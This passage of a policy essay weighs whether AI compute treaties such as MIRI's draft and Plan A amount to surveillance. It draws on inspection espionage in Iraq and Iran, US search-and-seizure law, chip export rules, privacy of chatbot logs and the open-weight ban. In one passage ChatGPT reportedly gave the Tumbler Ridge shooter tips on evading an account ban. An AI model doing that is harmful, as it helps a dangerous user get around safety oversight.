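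Governments have their own reasons to keep inspectors out of data centres, because inspections could expose intelligence work. An inspector who tours a civilian reactor learns little of military value. But to be sure that the United States wasn't training a secret model, Chinese inspectors might want to visit data centres where American intelligence agencies analyse information about China. The United States could exclude these sites, as it excludes sensitive sites from nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol, but they could house the kind of hidden project the treaty was meant to prevent.

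Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify two practical problems. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, but senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an AI inspectorate would struggle to recruit and keep good staff. The second problem is that AI changes substantially every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical convention's procedures have hardly changed since 1997. Inspectors' powers would need frequent revision, and each revision would be a chance to widen them, or to narrow them if inspectors were found to be collecting too much.

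Some defenders argue that chip control could be less invasive than nuclear control. Besides accepting the agency's inspections, countries guard their nuclear plants with armed police, restrict exports of a long list of equipment and keep weapon designs secret. American nuclear workers must pass background checks, drug tests and psychological assessments before they can move about a plant unescorted. A rule that expensive AI chips may run only approved software seems mild by comparison. Mobile phones and games consoles already reject software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, and most owners never notice.

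Critics reply that a phone maker's restriction isn't a legal mandate, and anyone who dislikes it can buy a computer without one. A treaty that controlled the software on all powerful chips would affect many more people than the few who handle uranium. The defenders would have a good case if the rule covered only data centre hardware and left ordinary processors unrestricted, since almost nobody owns an H100, but extending it to gaming cards would give the critics a good case.

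Nuclear research is also a mixed precedent. Governments keep weapon designs secret, but physicists openly publish work on lasers that might one day make it easier to enrich uranium. This openness is tolerable partly because inspectors can still track uranium however it is enriched. The closest equivalent in AI is the chip, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A treaty that left research free would therefore be easier to live with but might gradually become less effective.

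### Inspectors who spied

Iraq is the clearest case of inspection becoming espionage. After the Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had almost no staff of its own, so it borrowed experts from governments. It installed cameras at suspect sites and sent the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays.

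In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used this system for its own purposes for about three years. Agents working as UNSCOM technicians had hidden equipment in the relays to intercept the Iraqi military's microwave communications, without telling the commission's leaders. UNSCOM also had its own eavesdropping programme to discover how Iraq was concealing weapons, which made it harder to tell inspection from spying. The Iraqi government had complained of spies for years. Many people had dismissed the complaints as an excuse, which they partly were, but they were also partly correct.

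By then the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, in December 1998, and UNSCOM's inspectors never returned. The UN replaced the commission with a new body that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI inspectorate could copy this sensible reform, but it wouldn't have prevented a foreign agency from tampering with the equipment. To prevent that, the inspected country would need to examine every device before installation, as Baker and colleagues recommend for the sensors in data centres.

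Iran has made similar accusations more recently, with less evidence. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States joined the attack. The deputy speaker of Iran's parliament then said that Iran would no longer allow the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, or its cameras at nuclear sites because sensitive information about the sites had turned up in Israeli documents, according to EghtesadOnline's *Iran bars Grossi, IAEA cameras from nuclear sites* (2025). An adviser to the speaker claimed that Grossi had given scientists' names to Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Another lawmaker, quoted by Iran International, said that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes.

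None of these claims has been independently confirmed. The newspaper Kayhan went further and linked Grossi to Israel's intelligence service. The Jerusalem Post noted that he hadn't directly answered the allegation and had said his priority was to get inspectors back to the sites. According to the IAEA, Grossi wrote to Iran's foreign minister to propose a meeting. In a later report, the IAEA (2025) maintained that Iran couldn't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. But it offered advance notice of inspections at undamaged plants and said its methods could take account of Iran's security concerns.

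Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that, days before the war, the agency's director, Grossi, said Iran had secretly obtained and analysed its confidential documents some years earlier. The agency said it had "conclusive evidence". An inspected state can thus spy on its inspectors, and it has good reason to if it wants to know what they suspect.

The quarrel has left the agency with large gaps in its knowledge. By the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president reportedly signed a law suspending cooperation (IAEA, 2025). According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites by November 2026. They had planned to see a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June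 2025, the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Reuters learned this from a confidential report that the agency had sent to its member states, which suggests that Iran's general worry about leaks is reasonable, even if the story about the shoes is not.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments worried about inspectors spying long before UNSCOM. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, uses a dispute from early 1963 as its main example. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

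In settling on seven or three inspections a year, each side was deciding how much doubt it could accept and how many foreigners it wanted near its military sites. Neither number came from seismology. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments left 35 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random. Seven visits would give them a one in five chance of reaching a particular secret test, and three visits about one in twelve, so neither would make a government certain. The two sides also disagreed about other procedures. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

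MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year is also a judgment that can't be derived from the properties of chips. Governments would want more inspections if they feared a hidden project and fewer if they feared espionage.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman turned this problem into a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which Daley uses as his first warning. They start from a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would often be better off if they agreed to build less, yet such agreements are uncommon. Their explanation is that a state has to reveal enough to prove that it isn't cheating, and the same access can show its rival where it is weak. If a is the least transparency that would reassure the rival, and b is the most that the inspected state can safely allow, an agreement is possible only when

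a ≤ b

The condition is fairly easy to meet for large missiles in fixed silos, because a satellite can count silos without revealing how to destroy them. It is much harder to meet when the evidence of compliance would also reveal targets or trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman apply the theory to Iraq after the Gulf War, among other cases. Iraq's leaders had reason to fear that full openness would help the Americans attack them, and the interceptions through UNSCOM's relays confirmed that fear.

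Daley thinks AI makes the trade-off unstable. Better analysis lets inspectors detect cheating from less data, which lowers a. But it also lets them infer more about a company's methods or a government's plans from what they collect, which lowers b. Any remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents of the treaty a reason to demand more access. He therefore considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but don't have to limit them. This could suit both countries if neither expects a short lead to become permanent, since a country that expected to win outright would have little reason to warn its rival.

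Researchers are developing yes-or-no checks to avoid this problem, since a yes or no reveals almost nothing beyond compliance. Daley regards cryptographic checks as a possible step beyond simple logs. His argument still applies until those checks are secure enough for rival states, and even then it applies whenever an inspector has to follow up an unclear result in person.

### A state's secrets and a citizen's

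Coe and Vaynman describe a problem between states. A government that calls inspectors spies fears they might learn where its forces are, how good its technology is or which buildings to bomb, whereas a citizen who objects to surveillance fears that someone might read her messages or use information about her to control what she does. UNSCOM's hidden receivers were used to spy on Iraq's armed forces, so the case shows little about the privacy of ordinary Iraqis, who had far more to fear from their own secret police.

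States and citizens also have different remedies. A state can negotiate managed access, examine the equipment and, as a last resort, expel the inspectors, while a citizen needs a court or an independent regulator. Nuclear agreements offer citizens little recourse. A text on safeguards in Iran, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), asks the agency to respect "the rights of individuals", but it lists this alongside plant safety and the protection of secrets, and the negotiations are between the agency and the government. This matters little when inspectors are examining a drum of uranium, but it would matter a great deal if they had access to a chatbot's logs.

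A government's consent therefore resolves only its own objections, not those of its citizens. Two governments could agree to exchange records of what their citizens ask AI models, since neither would lose a military secret, but the result would be mass surveillance. They could also reject a count of chips that was harmless to citizens because it revealed too much about their military capacity. The interests of governments and citizens may even conflict over secrecy. Governments like inspection reports to be confidential, but citizens can't challenge data collection they don't know about.

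Sometimes the complaints coincide, because a list of names can endanger the people on it as well as state security. The claim that Grossi passed on scientists' names is unproven, but an Israeli ambassador said that Israel had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in the June war. Interviews with AI engineers would produce similar lists, showing who works on the most important models and what each person knows. An inspectorate could reduce the danger by giving interviewees code numbers and letting their employer keep the key, but inspectors would then find it harder to tell whether the company had sent the right people.

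## Is it ordinary regulation of an industry?

Few people describe health inspections of restaurants or safety inspections of factories as surveillance. In July 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that controls on AI chips belong in the same category as these inspections. His comparison works well for chip factories and large data centres, but less well for the people at the end of the supply chain.

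### Alexander's argument

Alexander distinguishes two ways in which a regulation can do harm. A ban on cocaine directly deprives people who enjoy cocaine, and enforcing the ban has also led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. He guesses that Plan A's direct effect would be to raise chip prices by a few per cent, in a market where the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. People who speak of a surveillance state must therefore mean the enforcement. He gives five reasons to expect it to be mild:

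1. The duties fall on chip factories, the companies that buy the chips, and data centres.
2. American law already puts similar duties on the makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories register and admit inspectors, and pharmacies have to show that their stock is secure.
3. Those rules exasperate doctors and patients and occasionally cause bad shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a panopticon. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14.
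4. There are fewer chip factories than medicine factories, and bigger companies own them, so the government should find them easier to supervise.
5. Banks already monitor everyone's ordinary payments, and hardly anyone calls that a dictatorship.

He concludes that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying its regulations are, and would otherwise barely change the balance between freedom and oppression. These figures are guesses. In a footnote, he gives his own estimate as 40th to 75th, a chip expert's as 20th to 95th, and that of Claude Fable, an AI model, as 60th to 97th. All three expect the rules to become much stricter, but they disagree about how strict the current rules are.

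Alexander also concedes some drawbacks outside the industry, including the ban on new open-weight models and a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware if production grows far beyond its present level. He asks critics to argue about drawbacks like these instead of using the word "surveillance".

The first premise is a fair description of Plan A. It is less true of MIRI's draft, which would also reach some university laboratories.

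### Medicines and banks

The medicine rules affect patients as well as factories and pharmacies. As Alexander himself mentions, a pharmacy that sells one of these drugs must record the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The database contains personal medical information about people who aren't suspected of any wrongdoing.

Police have found their own uses for such records, an example of function creep in a system that most Americans barely know exists. In 2013, after drugs disappeared from ambulances near Salt Lake City, a detective searched the prescription histories of all 480 employees of the local fire service without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two of them over their own prescriptions, and courts dismissed both cases. Utah later changed its law to require a warrant.

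Drug regulators keep records on patients because much of the harm comes from people taking too much of a drug like Xanax or reselling it, and regulators can't identify those people by counting pills at the factory. A treaty on training has less reason to follow the supply chain to private individuals, because the activity it restricts takes place in data centres. A treaty against dangerous uses of finished models would have much the same reason as drug regulators to keep records on users.

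Bank monitoring is even more intrusive. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and about 20 million reports of large cash transactions in 2023. The threshold for cash reports stayed at $10,000 for half a century. That sum was worth more than $75,000 in today's money when the rule began, so inflation gradually extended the rule to much smaller transactions without a legislative vote. A fixed compute threshold could also cover more training runs as training gets cheaper.

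Some of Alexander's readers rejected the comparison. One commented on Astral Codex Ten that drug scheduling and financial surveillance were among the worst regulations of the past 50 years, so likening chip controls to them was no defence. Another pointed out that Alexander's title denies that the plan is a surveillance state, when he could have called it a slightly dystopian but necessary evil. This reader argued that the denial entitled people to list the parts that looked like surveillance.

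Both replies are reasonable. An existing intrusion can't justify a new one, and someone who dislikes bank monitoring can consistently oppose chip monitoring too. Alexander's comparison is a stronger argument against people who accept bank monitoring but call chip monitoring tyranny. He makes a similar point about chatbots, noting that OpenAI employees had debated whether to tell the police about a user who went on to kill eight people in Canada in February 2026.

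### The chip rule of January 2026

Alexander also lists five controls on AI chips, including customer checks like those that banks carry out, and asks readers to guess which of them Plan A contains. He then reveals that the Trump administration had quietly enacted all five in January 2026. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), mostly confirms his account of what the rule requires. A company that wants an export licence under it must, among other things:

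- describe how its customer will keep military and other forbidden users from reaching the chips remotely;
- list the intended remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is;
- verify that a customer who rents out the chips won't pass on models trained on them to users the licence doesn't name, unless the bureau agrees;
- describe the physical security at the customer's site;
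- have an independent American laboratory check every shipment.

Alexander slightly overstates the last of these, since the laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip. More importantly, he omits that the rule covers only exports to China and Macau, and only chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. It also loosened the previous policy, under which the bureau presumed it would refuse such exports. An American company buying the same chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. The rule therefore shows that a government thinks it can run such checks, but not that Americans have accepted them at home, as Plan A would require.

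The bureau expects a modest increase in paperwork, with about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of form-filling in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems optimistic because applicants must also provide evidence about worldwide factory capacity.

The list of remote users is more worrying, because the text doesn't limit it to companies. If a Chinese cloud firm planned to rent H200s to graduate students, the US government could get their names. The bureau may also check an exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", and the law allowed it to issue the rule without first asking for public comments. Customer checks under a treaty could also collect individuals' names unless the drafters exempted small customers.

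### Owners of powerful home machines

One reader of the post had built a home computer from cheap old server parts in 2016 and hoped to do the same with today's high-end hardware once it was old. The reader feared having to register a workstation, though not losing a laptop, and would accept controls only on machines that draw too much power for an ordinary 120-volt socket.

A standard American household circuit can safely supply about 1,440 watts for long periods, and a server H100 draws up to 700, so one circuit could run at most two. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would draw up to 11,200 watts and need about eight circuits. For now, the limit is therefore well above what one household circuit can power. But MIRI counts in H100-equivalents, so if chips become eight times as energy-efficient, a machine on one circuit could reach the limit.

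Readers also argued about whether regulators could separate AI chips from other chips. Sceptics said that graphics and AI both depend on linear algebra, so any useful chip could also do AI work. Others replied that AI chips have large circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices and a lot of very fast memory beside them, which makes them far quicker at running large models. One added that the law often draws arbitrary lines. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, objects to rodent hairs in apple butter only when they average four or more per 100 grams.

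A sceptic answered that nobody profits from adding hair to apple butter, whereas chip makers would design products just under the limit, and regulators would respond by extending the rule to cover them. Something like this has already happened. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling slightly slower versions there. Only a year later the government tightened the rule to cover those versions and also Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090. Gamers didn't have to register anything, since the rule concerned exports, but a policy aimed at data centres now applied to a product for home computers.

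### Inspecting a business under American law

If treaty inspections are ordinary regulation, they should fit within the limits courts place on ordinary inspectors. In the United States, these limits come mainly from the Fourth Amendment, and the Supreme Court indicated in 1957 that a treaty can't override the Constitution.

In September 1975 a federal safety inspector visited Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company; it had come up in the agency's selection process. Bill Barlow, who ran it, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). The Court reasoned that the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes because it grew largely out of colonists' anger at British customs officers, who could search for smuggled goods wherever they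 liked and often did so on merchants' premises.

But the warrant the Court required is easy to get. An agency doesn't need to suspect a violation if it can show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often to visit each kind of workplace. The owner then learns from the warrant what the inspector may examine. Shavit's proposal to choose chips at random from a directory would suit such a warrant well.

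In some industries, the government can inspect a business without a warrant. In November 1982, five plainclothes police officers inspected Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard, where he took old cars apart. They copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked them on a police computer and found that some were stolen. An inspector under a chip treaty would do much the same with serial numbers. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court approved the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect less privacy. Even in such an industry, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating it and must need to inspect without a warrant. The law must also tell owners to expect inspections and limit their time, place and scope.

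AI data centres have no long history of regulation, but the U.S. Supreme Court doesn't require one. In Burger's case it repeated an earlier remark that it would be absurd to rule out warrantless inspections of a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power. However, the Court also allowed police to carry out the inspection, and prosecutors to use what they found to charge Burger with possessing stolen property. Evidence from a chip inspection could likewise support unrelated prosecutions unless Congress forbade it.

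*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is stricter. A city ordinance made hotels record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and methods of payment, and show the records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule, five to four, because a hotel couldn't ask a neutral person to review the demand before facing a penalty. The judges counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. They refused to add hotels, which in their view posed no clear and significant risk to the public. Whether judges would add AI data centres would therefore depend partly on whether they thought AI was dangerous, and the treaty's supporters and critics disagree about that too.

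A cloud company holds records about its customers much as a hotel holds records about its guests, so under *Patel* the company would probably get a chance to challenge an inspector's demand for those records. The customers would gain less, because the Court left in place the duty to keep guest records, and its ruling didn't help a guest whose hotel was willing to hand over the records.

Inspectors have more freedom to observe a site from outside than to enter it. When Dow Chemical refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect a 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, the agency hired an aerial photographer. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the photographs weren't a search, though it suggested that using satellites and other equipment unavailable to the public might require a warrant. Anyone can now buy satellite images of a data centre, so that reservation matters much less. Homes have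 more protection. In 2001 the Court ruled that police need a warrant to scan a house with a thermal camera. Inspectors could therefore probably measure the heat from a warehouse full of chips without a warrant, but would need one to scan a house for a rack of graphics cards.

Records about people raise a harder question. Under rulings from the 1970s, Americans generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they have given to a bank or telephone company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government should have gotten a full warrant before obtaining 127 days of location records, nearly 13,000 points in all, from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies. A chip register reveals nothing comparable, because a chip in a rack doesn't track anyone's movements. A log of when each customer sent requests to an AI model could reveal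 a good deal more.

*Carpenter* might not protect such a log, because the Court called its decision narrow and said it wasn't considering collection for foreign affairs or national security. A government would probably say an AI treaty served those purposes. The European judgments on phone records protect this kind of information more clearly. None of these rulings would help an engineer in Shanghai whose employer had to admit inspectors under Chinese law.

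### Inspections under the chemical weapons law

Congress has already had to fit international inspections into this legal framework. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires the government to ask a site's owner for consent before an inspection, and the owner may refuse for any reason or none. The government must then get a warrant from a judge. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant of the kind described in *Barlow's*, while a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning real grounds to expect evidence of a violation.

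The act also tries to keep inspections from being used for other purposes. An FBI agent must accompany the international inspectors, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so the visit can't become a search for pollution or safety violations. Companies can sue the US government for certain kinds of harm that the inspectors cause, which gives them better recourse than individuals have under the nuclear agreements.

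An AI treaty could copy most of this, but two parts of MIRI's draft would be harder to copy. If the "credible information" behind a challenge inspection came from a foreign intelligence agency that wouldn't reveal its source, an American judge might not find probable cause. Continuous monitoring also fits poorly with a warrant that authorises one visit. Congress would probably have to make consent a condition of running a large data centre, much as it licenses nuclear power plants, where federal inspectors work on site all year.

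### Carol Bond's chemical weapon

Congress was much less careful with the criminal part of the same act. The convention requires its members to apply its bans to private persons, so Congress made it a crime for anyone to possess or use a chemical weapon. The act's definition covered any amount of almost any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm a person or animal, unless it was meant for a peaceful purpose.

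Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, she repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the woman's letterbox, front door knob and car door handles. The woman suffered one minor burn, on her thumb, and rinsed it with water. The local police did little, but postal inspectors caught Bond on camera, and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

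The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014, seven years after her arrest. Chief Justice Roberts opened his opinion in *Bond v. United States* with John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas, a far more serious injury than the sore thumb in this case. He warned that the prosecutors' reading would turn the statute into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". All nine justices ruled for Bond. Six held that Congress hadn't clearly intended the law to cover such a local crime. The other three would have held that the treaty power gave the federal government no authority to punish her.

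Bond's case is evidence for the critics. Prosecutors applied a law based on a treaty about weapons of war to a marital dispute, which the treaty's negotiators presumably didn't have in mind. The Court's majority corrected this only by interpreting the statute, so Congress could try to restore the broader meaning with clearer wording. But Bond had deliberately tried to hurt someone, and state law already covered assault. Her case shows prosecutors overreaching, which is very different from a government using a treaty to control its population.

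Carrying out MIRI's draft would again require Congress to write criminal offences for private persons. A compute threshold would be a safeguard the chemical law lacked. A few grams of poison were enough to make Bond a federal criminal, whereas MIRI's draft exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP, a limit a hobbyist would struggle to exceed by accident. An offence of helping to develop superintelligence, without a compute threshold, could apply to far more people.

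### The First and Fourth Amendments

On thezvi, Mowshowitz discusses Ramez Naam's claim that Plan A violates the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. Precedents can't fully settle that claim, but they suggest which parts of the plan Naam has most reason to dislike.

The history of the Fourth Amendment partly supports him, because the colonists objected to inspections of businesses as well as homes. But they were angry mainly because officials could search wherever and whenever they liked. A law would remove most of that discretion if it set neutral criteria for choosing data centres and let their owners know exactly what inspectors could examine. Inspecting chips on those terms seems compatible with both the wording and the spirit of the amendment. Searching users' requests without suspecting any of the users would be much closer to what the colonists hated, but Plan A is meant to keep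 those requests private.

He has a better case under the First Amendment, though probably not against chip registration. The ban on training new open-weight models would stop companies from publishing the weights of those models, and another requirement would force them to release their research. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a model's weights are speech, but it has long made it very difficult for the government to block a publication in advance.

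Even a rule about equipment can threaten free speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The first $100,000 worth was exempt, so in one year only 11 publishers had to pay. The Court saw a danger that officials could use such a tax to punish a few large papers. A compute threshold also singles out a few large companies. A limit on all big training runs, whatever the models were for, would be easier to defend because it wouldn't target the press. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that a rule is harmless to liberty just because almost everyone falls below its threshold.

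Naam favours third-party audits of AI developers, and says he would change his mind about Plan A if he saw evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, escape control and plausibly turn against people. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam. An auditor with an employee's access would learn far more about a developer's staff and methods than an inspector who counts chips, so Naam's main objection to Plan A can't be how much outsiders would see. He wants power spread among companies, citizens and governments, but Plan A would let two governments decide how much AI training anyone may do.

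## Monitoring training without reading what people ask AI

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI. An inspector who monitors only training deals with company staff, code and machines. One who also monitors inference could come across what people type into chatbots, such as a tax problem, a draft resignation letter or a description of a rash. Whether a treaty would amount to mass surveillance therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can check training without reading users' requests.

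### The objection to Plan A

In July 2026, a critic of the AI Futures Project argued in a post called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A would not leave them alone. The plan would put optical taps, which copy the light passing through a fibre and the data it carries, on the connections of nearly all the chips that run AI models. According to the critic, governments could get this data unencrypted, making it technically trivial to read almost anything that people or companies ask an AI. Because the planners expect most of the economy to run on AI by then, governments could see product designs and campaign strategies as well as private conversations. The critic compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

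The planners do offer consumers some privacy through zero data retention, under which an AI provider doesn't store requests or answers. The critic thinks the offer is thin because the plan caps how much computing may run this way. These are the worldwide caps as the critic reports them:

| Treatment of users' data | Cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
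| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that users could expect, but not be certain, that the provider would keep nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, didn't dispute the figures in his reply.

Casual users might fare better than the percentages suggest. If each thousand-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes half a second on one H100, 100,000 H100s could in principle produce 17 billion answers a day, or 17 for each of a billion people. Real services get less out of each chip, and the critic says that only comparatively weak models would qualify. A good deal of ordinary chat could still fit under the cap, but the work of AI agents could not. If an agent that writes software all day uses ten million tokens, the same chips could support only about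 1.7 million agents. The guarantee would cover casual questions much better than the business, engineering and political work that most worries the critic.

Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, so people who disliked the monitoring couldn't run an equally good model on their own machines.

### What AI companies already read

AI companies already monitor a lot of what people ask. Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account because of posts that described gun violence, according to a passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw signs of real-world violence. The company's leaders decided that the posts didn't meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm, and they didn't contact the police. After the shooting, Canada's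 AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa.

OpenAI already had a way to notice worrying conversations, employees who assessed them, and a rule about when to call the police. This is surveillance even in Lyon's narrow sense, with protection as its purpose, and no treaty required it.

The monitoring failed to prevent the attack, and the response has mostly been pressure for more monitoring. ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), and OpenAI faces several lawsuits. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the Canadian government thought the revelations raised "serious questions" about the company. A company that fears being sued for staying silent has good reason to read more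 conversations and call the police sooner.

Alexander remarks that, ironically, only Plan A would ever end this monitoring, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. But a government could require zero data retention without a treaty on chips, and a company could offer it voluntarily. It also might not end the monitoring, since software can scan a message as it arrives without storing it. A provider that kept nothing might still have blocked the attacker's requests, but it would have had little to show the police afterwards.

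A court order can also override a promise to delete conversations, so conversations are safest when nobody records them. During a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge made the company preserve all its ChatGPT data. The judge later lifted the order, with some exceptions (Willison, 2025). In November 2025 OpenAI was objecting to another demand, to hand over tens of millions of conversations. It argued that courts don't let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

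### Would Plan A make this worse?

Kokotajlo replied to the critic that the other likely futures are worse for privacy. He expects Plan A to produce more frontier AI companies, in more countries, and to let the public see how they train AI and how governments regulate them. That would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power over AI. He made an exception only for Plan S, the most drastic alternative his group had considered.

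He also conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with zero data retention for a much larger share of inference. This concession matters more than his comparison with other futures, because it means that a government could adopt the plan without the two features that most alarm the critic. Dropping the ban would carry risks, though. When a reader predicted that terrorists would engineer pandemics if companies could keep releasing open-weight models, one of the planners agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst.

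Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objected that Plan A's network taps would give the state new means of repression, and that the plan's checks were designed to catch cheating on the deal rather than abuse. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that governments already have most of the power that people fear. It says that the US government can already see what is going on in data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see it too.

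That is a fair defence of publishing the code that trains AI models, but not of access to conversations, because a user gains nothing when a second government can read what she wrote.

Getting records from a company also differs in practice from having equipment on its cables. As one reader of the July post pointed out, US authorities can now compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. To abuse this power, they have to lie to the company about their reasons. The company can refuse and go to court, and it can tell the public how many demands it receives. A government that could read the data from its own taps wouldn't need to ask the company. A reader of the reply to Krier also noted that a government uses up political capital when it exercises its existing powers, and that it might lose in court. I think these obstacles matter, because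 they make up much of the protection people have today.

The critic's strongest point is that the plan includes elaborate arrangements to stop either government from abandoning the limits on AI, but nothing comparable to hold a government to the privacy rules. The critic calls zero data retention "a completely detachable part of the plan". Another reader asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could agree to the same plan without zero data retention. Kokotajlo accepted that the two governments might start with his version and switch to a more authoritarian one, but said the same could happen under any other plan. He asked whether the critic knew how to stop governments from being authoritarian.

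The critic is right about the incentives. The US government would want to know if China were secretly training a model, but it would lose little if China read its own citizens' chats with AI, so it would have little reason to object. China would have the same incentives toward the United States.

A more hopeful reader thought that competition might help protect privacy, because companies with equally good models would need another selling point. European governments might also audit one another's data centres, since they would want to process state secrets on a European company's models without their neighbours reading them. The critic doubted that outsiders would get the same protection, or that the EU, China and the United States value privacy enough to compete on it.

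### The ban on open-weight models

Someone who runs a model on her own computer doesn't send her requests to anyone. Plan A would let people keep the open-weight models they already had, but after 2030 those models would slowly fall behind.

Few private individuals can run the largest models anyway. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs a terabyte of memory. That takes 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost $520,000 at Alexander's price. A hospital or law firm could afford this, but most households would have to use a much smaller model. Thirteen chips is within MIRI's limit of 16, so MIRI's draft would leave such a machine uninspected. The draft's cap on training would still stop anyone from producing a new model of that quality.

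The critic thinks the ban would harm people who never run a model themselves. With open weights, a medium-sized company can use servers it controls, and consumers can buy access from small firms, such as Tinfoil, that specialise in privacy. The critic also compares open weights to strong encryption. If enough people use encryption, using it doesn't look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they come to fear their government. One of the critic's opponents agreed that giving up open weights would be a real loss for privacy but wasn't sure about the comparison with encryption.

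The planners want the ban because it takes far less computing power to train the safeguards out of a finished model than to train a dangerous one from scratch. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. By 2035 the planners expect about ten companies, in three to six countries, to have at least a quarter of the leading developer's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban and ignore the duty to publish, and because the United States can usually get foreign companies to block American users.

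He also suspects that open-weight models may disappear even without a ban. The latest ones cost over $100 million to train, and if a model costs $10 billion in 2030, a company may not want to give it away. In that case, users would lose little from the ban. But if companies would otherwise have kept releasing good models, the ban would remove a form of privacy that doesn't depend on any provider or government keeping its word.

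### Why monitors look at inference at all

Training and inference run on the same chips. They also share much of the same arithmetic, which makes it easier to pass one off as the other. Of the six operations per weight in the rule of thumb for training, two are the calculation a model performs when it answers a request, and the other four are used to work out how to change the weights.

Newer methods of training also include long stretches of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A program scores the attempts, and the computers then adjust the weights to make successful ones more likely. Every attempt is inference. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each task, all of similar length, and the developer trains it only on the best one. For each token of the chosen attempt:

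generating the attempts: 16 × 2N = 32N

training on the best one: 6N

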